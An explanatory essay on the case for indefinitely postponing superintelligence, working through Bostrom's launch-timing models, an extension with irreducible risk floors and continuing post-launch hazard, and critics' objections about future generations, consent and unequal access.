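# High irreducible risk and the case for indefinitely postponing superintelligence

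## What indefinite postponement means

Indefinite postponement of superintelligence is the policy of not building it until some stated condition holds, with no set end date. The argument for it is that such a system is difficult to make safe. If preparation reduces the danger very slowly, or stops reducing it after a while, people who follow the usual advice to wait a few years and prepare may never reach a point where building it looks sensible. Critics reply that waiting also harms people who are alive now and want to go on living. The question has reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

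### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces a note that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 public call for a prohibition. The note uses the phrase "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The organisers' press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most" instead, a threshold that a system would reach sooner.

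Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence and performs at roughly human level across cognitive work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. A ban on superintelligence therefore probably has to restrict AI development well before it reaches that level.

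Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, or people generally, intend. Control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whatever its goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) treats alignment with the developers as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safeguards might keep a system with the wrong goals under control. Someone who argues for indefinite postponement because alignment is impossible must therefore also show that the safeguards would fail.

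People most fear a failure they cannot undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

Launch is the moment when superintelligence is built and released. This is a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that there may be no such moment, only a long series of advances and deployments, but he keeps the single date because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. Launch risk is the probability that a launch at a given date ends in human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates of it are hard to compare, partly because people count different outcomes. Bostrom's figure covers only extinction, and he thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence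 would kill everyone. Someone with the same beliefs about the technology who also counts permanent subjugation will arrive at a higher number.

### Pause, conditional prohibition, renunciation

People use the word "ban" for at least three policies. One is a pause, which has a fixed length. In Bostrom's example, an American and a Chinese project are nearly tied, and their governments agree to suspend large training runs for a set period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle. Work resumes when the period ends, regardless of what researchers have learned.

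Indefinite postponement is a conditional prohibition, which ends when its lifting condition is met. That condition is whatever somebody must show, or agree to, before building may start again. In the 2025 Statement, the conditions are scientific consensus on safety and public support. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would last until the critical alignment problems are solved, which could take decades. Indefinite postponement has no end date because nobody knows when the condition will be met, and supporting it is consistent with hoping that it ends. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

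Permanent renunciation is a decision never to build superintelligence under any condition. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders takes this line: Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it would ban superintelligence permanently. The same bill would pause other advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), so it renounces one technology and conditionally halts another. (A later legislature could of course repeal it. "Permanent" describes the aim.)

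People's positions on superintelligence are easy to misclassify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, sound like renouncers because they want a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory of the Statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Anyone who thinks even a safe superintelligence would be no gain has a reason to renounce it that does not depend on the risk.

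Temporary and conditional prohibitions can also become permanent. Bostrom worries that this could happen to a short moratorium through repeated extension, with the people in charge deciding to wait each time the launch date arrives. A strict enough condition for lifting a prohibition can have the same effect. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent, but he concedes that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a blanket prohibition, and he settles for a solid majority. Similarly, a prohibition with a safety condition never ends if the risk never falls far enough to satisfy it.

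### How launch risk might change over time

Whether the risk falls far enough depends on how it changes over time. Suppose launching today would carry an 80 percent risk. The table uses invented figures to show three cases. In one, the risk halves every year. In another, it shrinks by 1 percent of its current value every year. In the third, it falls fairly quickly at first and then levels off at 40 percent.

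| Years of preparation | Fast fall | Slow fall | High floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 72% | 54% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 48% | 40% |
| 200 | almost 0 | 11% | 40% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 40% |

A decision-maker who will accept at most a 5 percent risk waits four years if the risk falls fast and about 276 years if it falls slowly. Both waits end, but if the risk never falls below 40 percent, she waits forever.

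A risk that keeps falling towards zero, however slowly, eventually drops below any given level. So if a successful launch would be better than never launching, the risk will at some point be low enough to make launching the better choice. A slow decline can put that point very far in the future, but it will still come unless the risk has a floor above the level at which launching becomes worthwhile. Bostrom's tables include both results. In a version of his model that discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, the recommended wait is 825 years if the launch risk starts at 99 percent and shrinks by a thousandth of its value annually. If the risk does not shrink at all, the recommendation is never to launch.

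Bostrom finds that very slow safety progress often favours launching *earlier*, since each year of delay reduces the risk so little. Nor does a floor on the risk necessarily rule out launching. Once preparation has stopped helping, there is no point in waiting longer to launch, so the choice is between launching and never launching. Which is better depends on what never launching would be like. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) argues that if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes always stays above some minimum, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because otherwise extinction is only a matter of time. A floor therefore justifies never launching only if it is high compared with how bad never launching would be.

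In the table, the risk after ten years, and even after fifty, is lower with a floor than in slow decline. An observer who saw only those decades would think the floor case more hopeful. Early progress is good news, but it is weak evidence of where progress will stop.

### Risks that come once and risks that build up

Launch risk arises only once, while other risks recur every year and add up. Binder calls the first kind a transition risk and the second, which comes from continuing to live in a vulnerable condition, a state risk.

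Before launch, the yearly risk is the background hazard, which is the chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Its size depends greatly on whether the risk is of an individual's death or of human extinction. Bostrom's model gives the average living person a mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year, mostly from ordinary ageing and illness, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. For human extinction, Binder uses an illustrative rate of 0.1 percent a year, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

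Even if the launch of a superintelligence goes well at first, there may be a continuing hazard, meaning some chance of catastrophe in each year that follows. The system could behave well for ten years and then change, or its makers' safeguards could wear out. This matters for postponement because a risk estimate that covers only the first few years would miss most of the continuing hazard. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023) start from the philosopher Toby Ord's idea that humanity's future could be enormously long. They conclude that safety has to last through every decade of that future, which is a much higher bar than safety for a decade or two.

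### Roulette or surgery

Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, think that people cannot reliably explain, predict or verify what a superintelligent system will do, and that the problem of controlling it therefore has no solution. They accept that partial measures might make AI safer, but say that building superintelligence would still be Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber", one of the two comparisons that dominate this debate. They think developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, and that it is wise to stop until then. They ask for a pause, although an argument that control is impossible in principle would seem to support renunciation.

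The analogy to Russian roulette assumes that a player loses nothing by refusing to play. Hunt and Yampolskiy make a similar claim about AI: "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence." If they are right, hardly any risk from launching superintelligence is worth taking, and an irreducible risk of even a few percent would be a good reason to wait indefinitely.

Bostrom rejects the comparison for this reason. He points out that some 170,000 people die every day and that civilisation faces other dangers that look set to grow. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Without it, her risk on any given day is small, but it adds up, and she can expect to live only a few more months. She may still do well to wait if a more skilful surgeon is on the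 way, though not for too long. In Bostrom's model, a superintelligence that cures ageing raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400.

The surgery analogy depends on the assumption that the patient will die without the operation. That is true of everyone now alive, barring a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, but it is much less clearly true of humanity, which has so far continued as its members have died. Bostrom openly takes a person-affecting view, which judges a policy by its effects on people who already exist, and sets aside the impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever live. Häggström objects that this choice decides the answer, because the calculation leaves out concern for future generations. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which surgeons get from the patient before operating.

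Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts about Bostrom's paper. One complained that a utilitarian planner decides when to operate, leaving out the patient's own wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. Another pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as a superintelligence that obeys a powerful few who keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could form part of a more plausible mixed view and deserves working out. That seems a fair defence of the exercise, but it means that the surgery comparison alone is not enough for a government to decide what to do.

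Surgery is still the more useful of the two comparisons, because it leaves room for either answer. Patients sometimes sensibly refuse an operation when no surgeon can make it safe enough and life without it is tolerable. The case for indefinite postponement is that humanity is in this position, and it depends on several things that neither comparison can establish. One is how much of the risk, if any, can never be removed. Another is what would be lost by waiting, and whether to count the losses only of people alive now or also of everyone who might come after them. A ban would also have to hold, since one that lasts only until the least careful developer goes ahead may be worse than a launch by a careful one. Someone also has to specify what evidence would be enough to end the ban and who would judge it.

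## When a risk floor makes no launch date optimal

Bostrom develops his comparison between launching superintelligence and having surgery into a series of models. With a small addition, we can use them to calculate how high an irreducible risk must be before never launching becomes the better choice. The models adopt his person-affecting view, so the best policy is the one that gives the average living person the longest expected life.

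### Launch now or never

The simplest model allows two choices, launching today or never launching. It compares the 40 years the average person has left with the 1,400 they would have if the launch succeeded. The 40 years are roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the world's median age (a little over 30). Bostrom gets the 1,400 by assuming that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year.

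Suppose a launch kills everyone at once with probability x. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and it beats never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97.1 percent. At a risk of 95 percent, the average person can still expect 70 years. This is how the model can favour an immediate launch at 95 percent risk, a result that appals Häggström. At 99 percent the expectation drops to 14 years, and people do better without superintelligence.

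In reply to a reader, Bostrom objected to calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable". That figure is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy under his assumptions, and he says he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. The break-even risk is one minus the ratio of what people have without superintelligence to what a success would give them, here 1 − 40/1,400. Any change in the assumptions that raises this ratio lowers the break-even risk.

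### Choosing a date

The timing model lets a planner choose when to launch. It has four ingredients:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate at which preparation lowers that risk, so that after t years it is P(t) = p₀e^(−rt).

The expected remaining life of the average person, if launch happens after t years, is

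E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before launch, which rises from zero toward 40 years as the launch date moves further away. The second term is the product of her chance of still being alive at launch (78 percent after ten years), the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that success brings. A longer wait makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to benefit.

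To find the best date, consider putting off the launch by one more year. She gains that year of ordinary life, plus 1,400 years multiplied by however much the launch risk falls in the meantime. Against this, she has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. That costs her 35 years, which is 2.5 percent of 1,400, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. Waiting makes sense as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal at

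t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If this is zero or less, the best launch date is today. If the launch risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the best date is 22 years from now. By then the risk is down to 32 percent, and waiting another year would gain about 24 years of expected life and lose about the same.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to value each month of a pause in AI development. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. The rate r and any date that depends on it are therefore guesses.

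### Why slow progress usually means launching early

Very slow progress often favours an early launch, because waiting is worthwhile only if today's risk exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and this threshold rises as progress slows. The threshold is 19 percent if the risk falls by a tenth each year, 69 percent if it falls by a hundredth, and 93 percent if it falls by a thousandth.

If the launch risk is 80 percent, Bostrom's table gives a best wait of 13.8 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 14.3 years when it falls by 1 percent. When it falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because a year's delay would lower the risk only from 80 to 79.92 percent. That reduction and the extra year of ordinary life are together worth about two years to the average person, but she would lose seven years, on average, from the chance of missing the launch.

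Bostrom treats never launching as a "corner case", which arises when the initial risk is extremely high and safety improvements are negligible or absent. In his table without discounting, it occurs only at a 99 percent risk with no safety progress. At the same risk, progress of even 0.1 percent a year makes it optimal to launch after 58 years. In this model, the belief that safety research is close to useless therefore doesn't justify never building superintelligence unless the risk is also above 97 percent. Below that level, useless research is a reason not to delay the launch.

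### Adding a floor

In Bostrom's tables the launch risk either falls towards zero, at some speed, or does not fall at all. A risk floor lies in between. The extension that follows is not his, though it keeps the rest of his model. Let the risk fall towards a floor f:

P(t) = f + (p₀ − f)e^(−rt)

Only the part above the floor shrinks. Putting this into E(t) and setting the derivative to zero gives

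m₁ − m₀(1 − P) + r(P − f) = 0

Writing u for the part of the risk above the floor, so that P = f + u, turns this into u(m₀ + r) = m₀(1 − f) − m₁. Since u equals (p₀ − f)e^(−rt), the best date is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ (p₀ − f)(m₀ + r) / (m₀(1 − f) − m₁) ]

With f = 0 this is the earlier formula. Once the floor f reaches 1 − m₁/m₀, or about 97.1 percent, the denominator is no longer positive and the equation has no solution. At or above that level, every further year of waiting adds a little to expected life, which approaches 40 years without reaching a peak, so no launch date is optimal.

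The one-year comparison explains why the limit is the same 97.1 percent as in the choice between launching now and never. Once more preparation can no longer lower the risk, waiting another year gains only that year. It gives up 35 years multiplied by the chance of success, which is less than one year only if that chance is below 1 in 35, meaning the risk is above 97.1 percent.

In the table's example, the risk of launching today is 99 percent, and the part of that risk above the floor shrinks by 5 percent a year.

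| Floor | Best delay | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 years | 32% | 566 years |
| 50% | 22.5 years | 65% | 293 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 92% | 75 years |
| 96% | 41 years | 96.4% | 44 years |
| 97% | 73 years | 97.05% | 40.2 years |
| above 97.1% | never | none | 40 years |

A floor of 50 percent halves the expected gain from superintelligence but delays the optimal launch date by less than five months. The floor leaves less risk for waiting to remove, but it also makes the launch less valuable, so people lose less by missing it. These two effects almost cancel. Only very high floors change the date much, and there the change is abrupt. The optimal wait is 73 years at a floor of 97 percent and 96 years at 97.1 percent, and at 97.2 percent it is optimal never to launch.

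The last column has no such jump. With a floor of 97 percent, launching on the best date adds less than three months for the average person compared with never launching. A planner who is unsure whether the risk is above or below the threshold would therefore lose almost nothing, by the model's measure, if she chose wrongly. Any consideration outside the model, such as a modest concern for people not yet born, would decide the matter.

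A planner who is unsure about the floor itself is in a different position. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that the floor is 99 percent, but sees a 10 percent chance that there is no floor. If she can learn nothing more, the best she can do is act on the average, which is about 89 percent, and launch after some 26 years. A small chance of complete success is worth so much in this model that believing in a very high floor is not enough for "never". She has to be nearly certain of it. (If she could find out which case she was in, she would do better to launch only in the good one.)

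The example starts from a 99 percent risk because a higher floor lengthens the wait only when today's risk is above 97.1 percent, and shortens it when the risk is lower. If the risk today is 90 percent and the part above the floor again shrinks by 5 percent a year, the best delay is 20 years with no floor, about 18.5 years with a floor of 50 percent and 11 years with a floor of 80 percent. The planner will have to accept most of the risk whenever the launch happens, so there is less reason to delay it.

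This result is awkward for supporters of indefinite postponement. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 80 percent and levels off at 40 percent, with the part above the floor shrinking by a tenth each year. A decision-maker who accepts at most a 5 percent risk never launches. One who maximises the life expectancy of people now alive launches after 12 years, at a risk of 51 percent. Both hold the same view of the technology, but the first compares the risk with a fixed limit, while the second compares it with the alternative, which in this model is that everyone now alive dies of other causes.

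### How the threshold moves

A threshold of 97 percent leaves almost no room for indefinite postponement, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The table calculates every threshold as one minus the ratio of the value of life without a launch to the value of life after a successful one. Both values are in years, after any discounting or adjustment for quality.

| Assumptions | Without launch | After success | Never launch if the floor is above |
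|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 3% yearly discounting | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| 3% discounting, life after launch twice as good | 18 | 65 | 72% |
| 3% discounting, life after launch ten times as good | 18 | 326 | 94% |

Discounting has the largest effect of any change that doesn't involve the technology. Bostrom uses the term for pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life only because it is further in the future. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years are worth the equivalent of 18, and 1,400 are worth 33. The gain from a successful launch falls from 35-fold to less than twofold, so an irreducible risk of 45 percent is enough to rule out launching. Bostrom's own results for a risk that never falls are consistent with this threshold. With 3 percent discounting, it is best to launch at once if the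 risk is 20 percent and never to launch if it is 50 percent. For the risk that levels off at 40 percent, just under the threshold, discounting lengthens the best delay from 12 years to 32.

Discounting also produces some finite waits that, for a policy meant to serve existing people, are practically the same as never launching. The 825-year wait in Bostrom's 3 percent table ends with a launch at a risk of 43 percent. With a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, fewer than ten of the eight billion people alive at the start would live to see it.

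A better life after launch, by contrast, raises the threshold above which never launching is the better choice. The threshold rises from 44 to 72 percent if that life is twice as good as life now, and to 94 percent if it is ten times as good. Bostrom notes that quality has only a limited effect on timing, because it can be worth waiting to make success more likely however good the outcome. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that shrinks by 5 percent a year towards zero, the planner waits whenever the risk exceeds 52 percent, even if the outcome would be infinitely good. Quality has no such limit in its effect on whether to launch at all, since a good enough outcome outweighs any risk floor short of certain death. Anyone who wants to refuse forever because of a 60 or 70 percent floor must either doubt that the outcome would be good enough or reject weighing it against extinction in this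 way.

The 33 percent figure is Bostrom's own and assumes a superintelligence that does nothing about ageing. People who doubt that superintelligence would bring radical life extension, or who expect medicine to achieve much of it without superintelligence, should use a threshold closer to 33 percent than to 97 percent.

He also adds risk aversion to the model, so that an extra ten years count for more in a short life than in a very long one. This makes most of the optimal delays a little longer. When the risk does not fall at all, the results stay the same for every level of risk he lists. It is still best to launch at once if the risk is 50 percent or less, and never to launch if it is 80 percent or more.

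In the risk-averse version, repeated recalculation can also lead to endless delay. One reader of Bostrom's paper suspected that the best date would never arrive, since a planner who repeated the calculation each year might get the same wait every time. This does not happen in the basic model, with or without a floor, because the launch risk falls as she waits and each year that passes takes exactly one year off the remaining wait. With risk aversion, it nearly can. If the risk is 50 percent and shrinks by 0.1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 1.9 years. After waiting that long, a planner who started afresh and counted only the life still ahead would face a risk of 49.9 percent and get almost the same answer, so she could postpone for centuries without ever deciding to wait that long.

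### Progress that slows to a crawl

Research tends to solve the easier problems first, so Bostrom's multiphase model drops the constant rate of progress assumed so far. Before AGI exists, researchers can only work on weaker systems, and they make moderate progress. Once they can study the real system, he expects a "safety windfall". In his scenarios the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, at 25 percent for a year, and at 5 or 10 percent for the next five years. After that it falls by only 2 percent a year, indefinitely, as researchers turn to fundamental questions or new designs.

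This last phase is the closest thing in his paper to a floor, although the risk still halves about every 34 years. It doesn't change the best launch dates in his main results, which combine 3 percent discounting, doubled quality of life and risk aversion. Across eight scenarios and starting risks from 1 to 99 percent, the longest pause after AGI arrives is 6.3 years, which is when the slow phase begins. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and third-phase progress is 5 percent a year, a planner facing a starting risk of 99 percent launches at that point, when the risk is about 40 percent. She would do the same if research stopped there, because she would not have waited through the slow phase anyway and 40 percent is too low for her to refuse to launch at all.

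A decision-maker who also controls the speed of development often does best to hurry. In one scenario, AGI would normally take 20 years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year until then. Even if the risk starts at 99 percent, her best plan is to reach AGI early and launch it 9.3 years before it would otherwise arrive. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

If he is right about the windfall, the floor may depend partly on the policy. A prohibition that stops work well before AGI keeps researchers in the first phase, studying systems that differ from the one that matters. The risk might then level off higher than it would if they could study the real system, and supporters of the ban could take this as proof that the risk was irreducible. But the windfall is an assumption. It requires that people can confine a system capable of catastrophe while they study it,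 and someone who doubts this has no reason to hurry towards the windfall.

### A hazard that continues after launch

Bostrom's models leave out any continuing hazard. If the launch succeeds, people face only the small death rate m₁ from then on.

Gan makes a similar distinction within AI development between the "step hazard" of each advance to a stronger model and the "state hazard" of having a model in use. A state hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A pause stops the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard of models already in use continues. The risks of existing AI therefore belong in the background hazard that people face while superintelligence is postponed.

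Replacing m₁ with m₁ + h adds a continuing hazard h to the timing model. This again extends Bostrom's model and, without discounting, gives the following results.

| Continuing hazard per year | Life expectancy after a successful launch | Never launch if the floor is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% |
| 0.5% | 175 years | 77% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% |
| 2% | 48 years | 17% |
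| 2.5% | 39 years | never launch, even with no floor |

Each additional 0.1 percentage point of yearly hazard lowers the threshold by four percentage points. A hazard of 1 percent a year, though small compared with the launch risks in this debate, removes more than nine-tenths of the life that success would bring. Adding a 3 percent discount rate to that hazard lowers the threshold to 26 percent.

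The continuing hazard also lengthens the wait when there is no floor. In the earlier example, with a risk that starts at 99 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, the best delay grows from 22 years to 32 if the continuing hazard is 1 percent, and to 56 if it is 2 percent. At about 2.4 percent, the difference between m₀ and m₁, the delay becomes infinite. From that point a launch with no immediate risk at all would leave people with no more expected years than they have now. Preparation that lowers only the launch risk cannot help, however fast it goes. (A much better quality of life could still justify launching, as before.)

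This is a second way to reach "never". It does not require believing that the launch itself is almost certain to kill everyone, but it does require a large continuing hazard. At 2.5 percent a year, catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 28 years. The hazard must be large because it is compared with the rate at which individual people die, which is high. Someone who counts future generations would compare it with the yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, so a much smaller hazard would be enough to rule out launching.

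For no launch date to be optimal, the hazard must also persist. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and falls by a tenth each year, as people learn to manage the system or the system helps to secure itself. All the later risk then adds up to about 9 percent, which has nearly the same effect as a slightly riskier launch. Gan's model gives a reason to hope for such a decline, because in it safety knowledge gained now keeps protecting later, stronger systems. If safeguards instead wear out, or the system grows more capable faster than people learn to control it, the hazard could stay level or rise.

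Whether people could switch the system off matters just as much. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. Houlden's 2024 summary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, describes a simplified case in which people run AI for a chosen length of time, with unusually fast growth but higher existential risk, and then shut it down. With an off switch, a continuing hazard limits how long people should run the system, and a short run may be worthwhile even if a permanent one is not. Without an off switch, launching superintelligence means accepting all the later hazard, so the argument for never launching is much stronger.

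## What waiting costs people alive now and future generations

Every threshold for never launching superintelligence comes from comparing what people have without it with what a successful launch would give them. Bostrom sets both values for people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations has to set them differently and can arrive at a very different policy.

### Deaths during a delay

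In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, so more than 600 million would die during a ten-year postponement. He expects superintelligence to restore the old and sick to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, so most of those people could have gained centuries of life.

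These deaths are real, but his model places them too early. Sixty-two million deaths a year is about 0.8 percent of the eight billion people alive, while the model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. It matches the average remaining lifespan of 40 years by assuming that a person's chance of dying is the same at every age. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

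The model therefore makes the loss of expected life from a short delay look about three times as large as it is. In the earlier example of an 80 percent risk that falls by a thousandth each year, a year's delay lost the average person seven years of expected life and gained her about two. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the loss is also about two years, so the choice is close. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the lower death rate lengthens the best delay from 22 years to 41. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhere between the two.

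### Who loses most by delay

How long it makes sense for people to wait depends on how long they have left to live. The table applies Bostrom's timing formula to individuals, assuming a launch risk that starts at 80 percent and falls by 5 percent a year.

| Remaining life expectancy | Best delay | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 months | 79% |
| 10 years | 4 years | 66% |
| 40 years | 18 years | 32% |
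| 60 years | 24 years | 23% |

If the launch came after 18 years, the date that suits the average person, someone with a remaining life expectancy of ten years would have about a one in six chance of living to see it.

Poor and unhappy people also have reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose from failure and more to gain from success. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom finds that this does not quite make up for their shorter lives. They still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their youth does not give them more reason to wait. He concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should want superintelligence sooner than someone who simply adds up everyone's gains.

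Bostrom considers one view that favors waiting, which he calls the "full cup". It holds that about seventy years make a complete life and further years add little. If so, launching superintelligence early could deprive the young of a normal lifespan while offering the old almost nothing, so the best launch date would be much later. He rejects this view because he thinks long life seems unappealing only when it comes with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

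Many old people care about their grandchildren, who can wait longer. Bostrom replies that younger people care about their parents and grandparents too, and that the two concerns roughly cancel out.

### Whether success would bring long lives

Nobody can test whether superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. Doubting the figure lowers the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of curing ageing and would otherwise add just 20 years to life expectancy. The average person could then expect to live another 194 years after a success, and launching would still beat never launching at any risk below 79 percent. If the chance of a cure is 1 percent, the threshold is 45 percent.

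A slow rollout matters even less. If death rates stayed at current levels for 20 years after the launch while doctors tested and distributed the treatments, life expectancy after a success would be about 865 years and the threshold would be 95 percent.

Unequal access is a more serious problem. One reader on LessWrong asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and a launch risk above about 1 in 78,000 would outweigh the gain. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 percent, but the other nine-tenths would face the same risk of death without any benefit.

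Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the launch risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a policy that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years then scores the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The reader expected most people to find that policy horrible, and thought the gamble was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

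### If medicine treats ageing first

People who can live long lives without superintelligence have less to gain from it. The table shows how high the irreducible risk must be for never launching to be the better choice, assuming that medicine alone raises remaining life expectancy and that a successful launch still raises it to 1,400 years.

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Threshold, no discounting | Threshold, 3% yearly discounting |
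|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 44% |
| 100 years | 93% | 23% |
| 200 years | 86% | 12% |
| 700 years | 50% | 2% |
| 1,400 years | 0% | 0% |

Without discounting, the threshold doesn't fall far until medicine achieves nearly everything that superintelligence would, but for people who discount the future, even a moderate medical advance lowers it a lot. In the last row, superintelligence adds no years, so only a better quality of life could justify any risk. If life after launch were twice as good, the threshold there would be 50 percent.

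A medical breakthrough would also delay the best launch date. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with about the same risk of dying first as they would face in less than ten years at today's death rates.

In Bostrom's multiphase model, a lower death rate also lengthens the best pause. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 99 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It grows to 26 years if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old when the pause begins, and to 43 years if the discount rate is also lower. He still expects a launch eventually, because he assumes that superintelligence would also make life better and that safety research would keep making progress.

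The death rate could also rise. Systems just short of AGI might help people make bioweapons or swarms of autonomous drones, or might set off a major war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at a starting risk of 80 percent would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A LessWrong reader noted that he works through eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates the chance of radical life extension without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom himself says such a breakthrough could considerably delay the best date for launching superintelligence. Another reader argued that superintelligence and no progress aren't the only options, since people could get ambitious benefits from AI that is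 less autonomous and general.

In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait and that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. He took this as a further reason to pause as late as possible. This is a difficulty for a ban that has to stop general AI well before superintelligence, because such a ban might also stop some of the systems that would help medicine most. Bostrom was less hopeful about cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. He said the technology may already work but hardly anyone uses it. He also conceded that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" of AI development.

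### People who do not exist yet

Most criticism of the paper concerns the people it leaves out. One LessWrong reader argued that if any earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. The reader disagreed, noting that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. He also thought almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

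Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on comforts for the present population than on managing nuclear waste, and they often leave debts to their successors. A defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This evidence is consistent with most people caring about future generations, but less than about themselves and their families.

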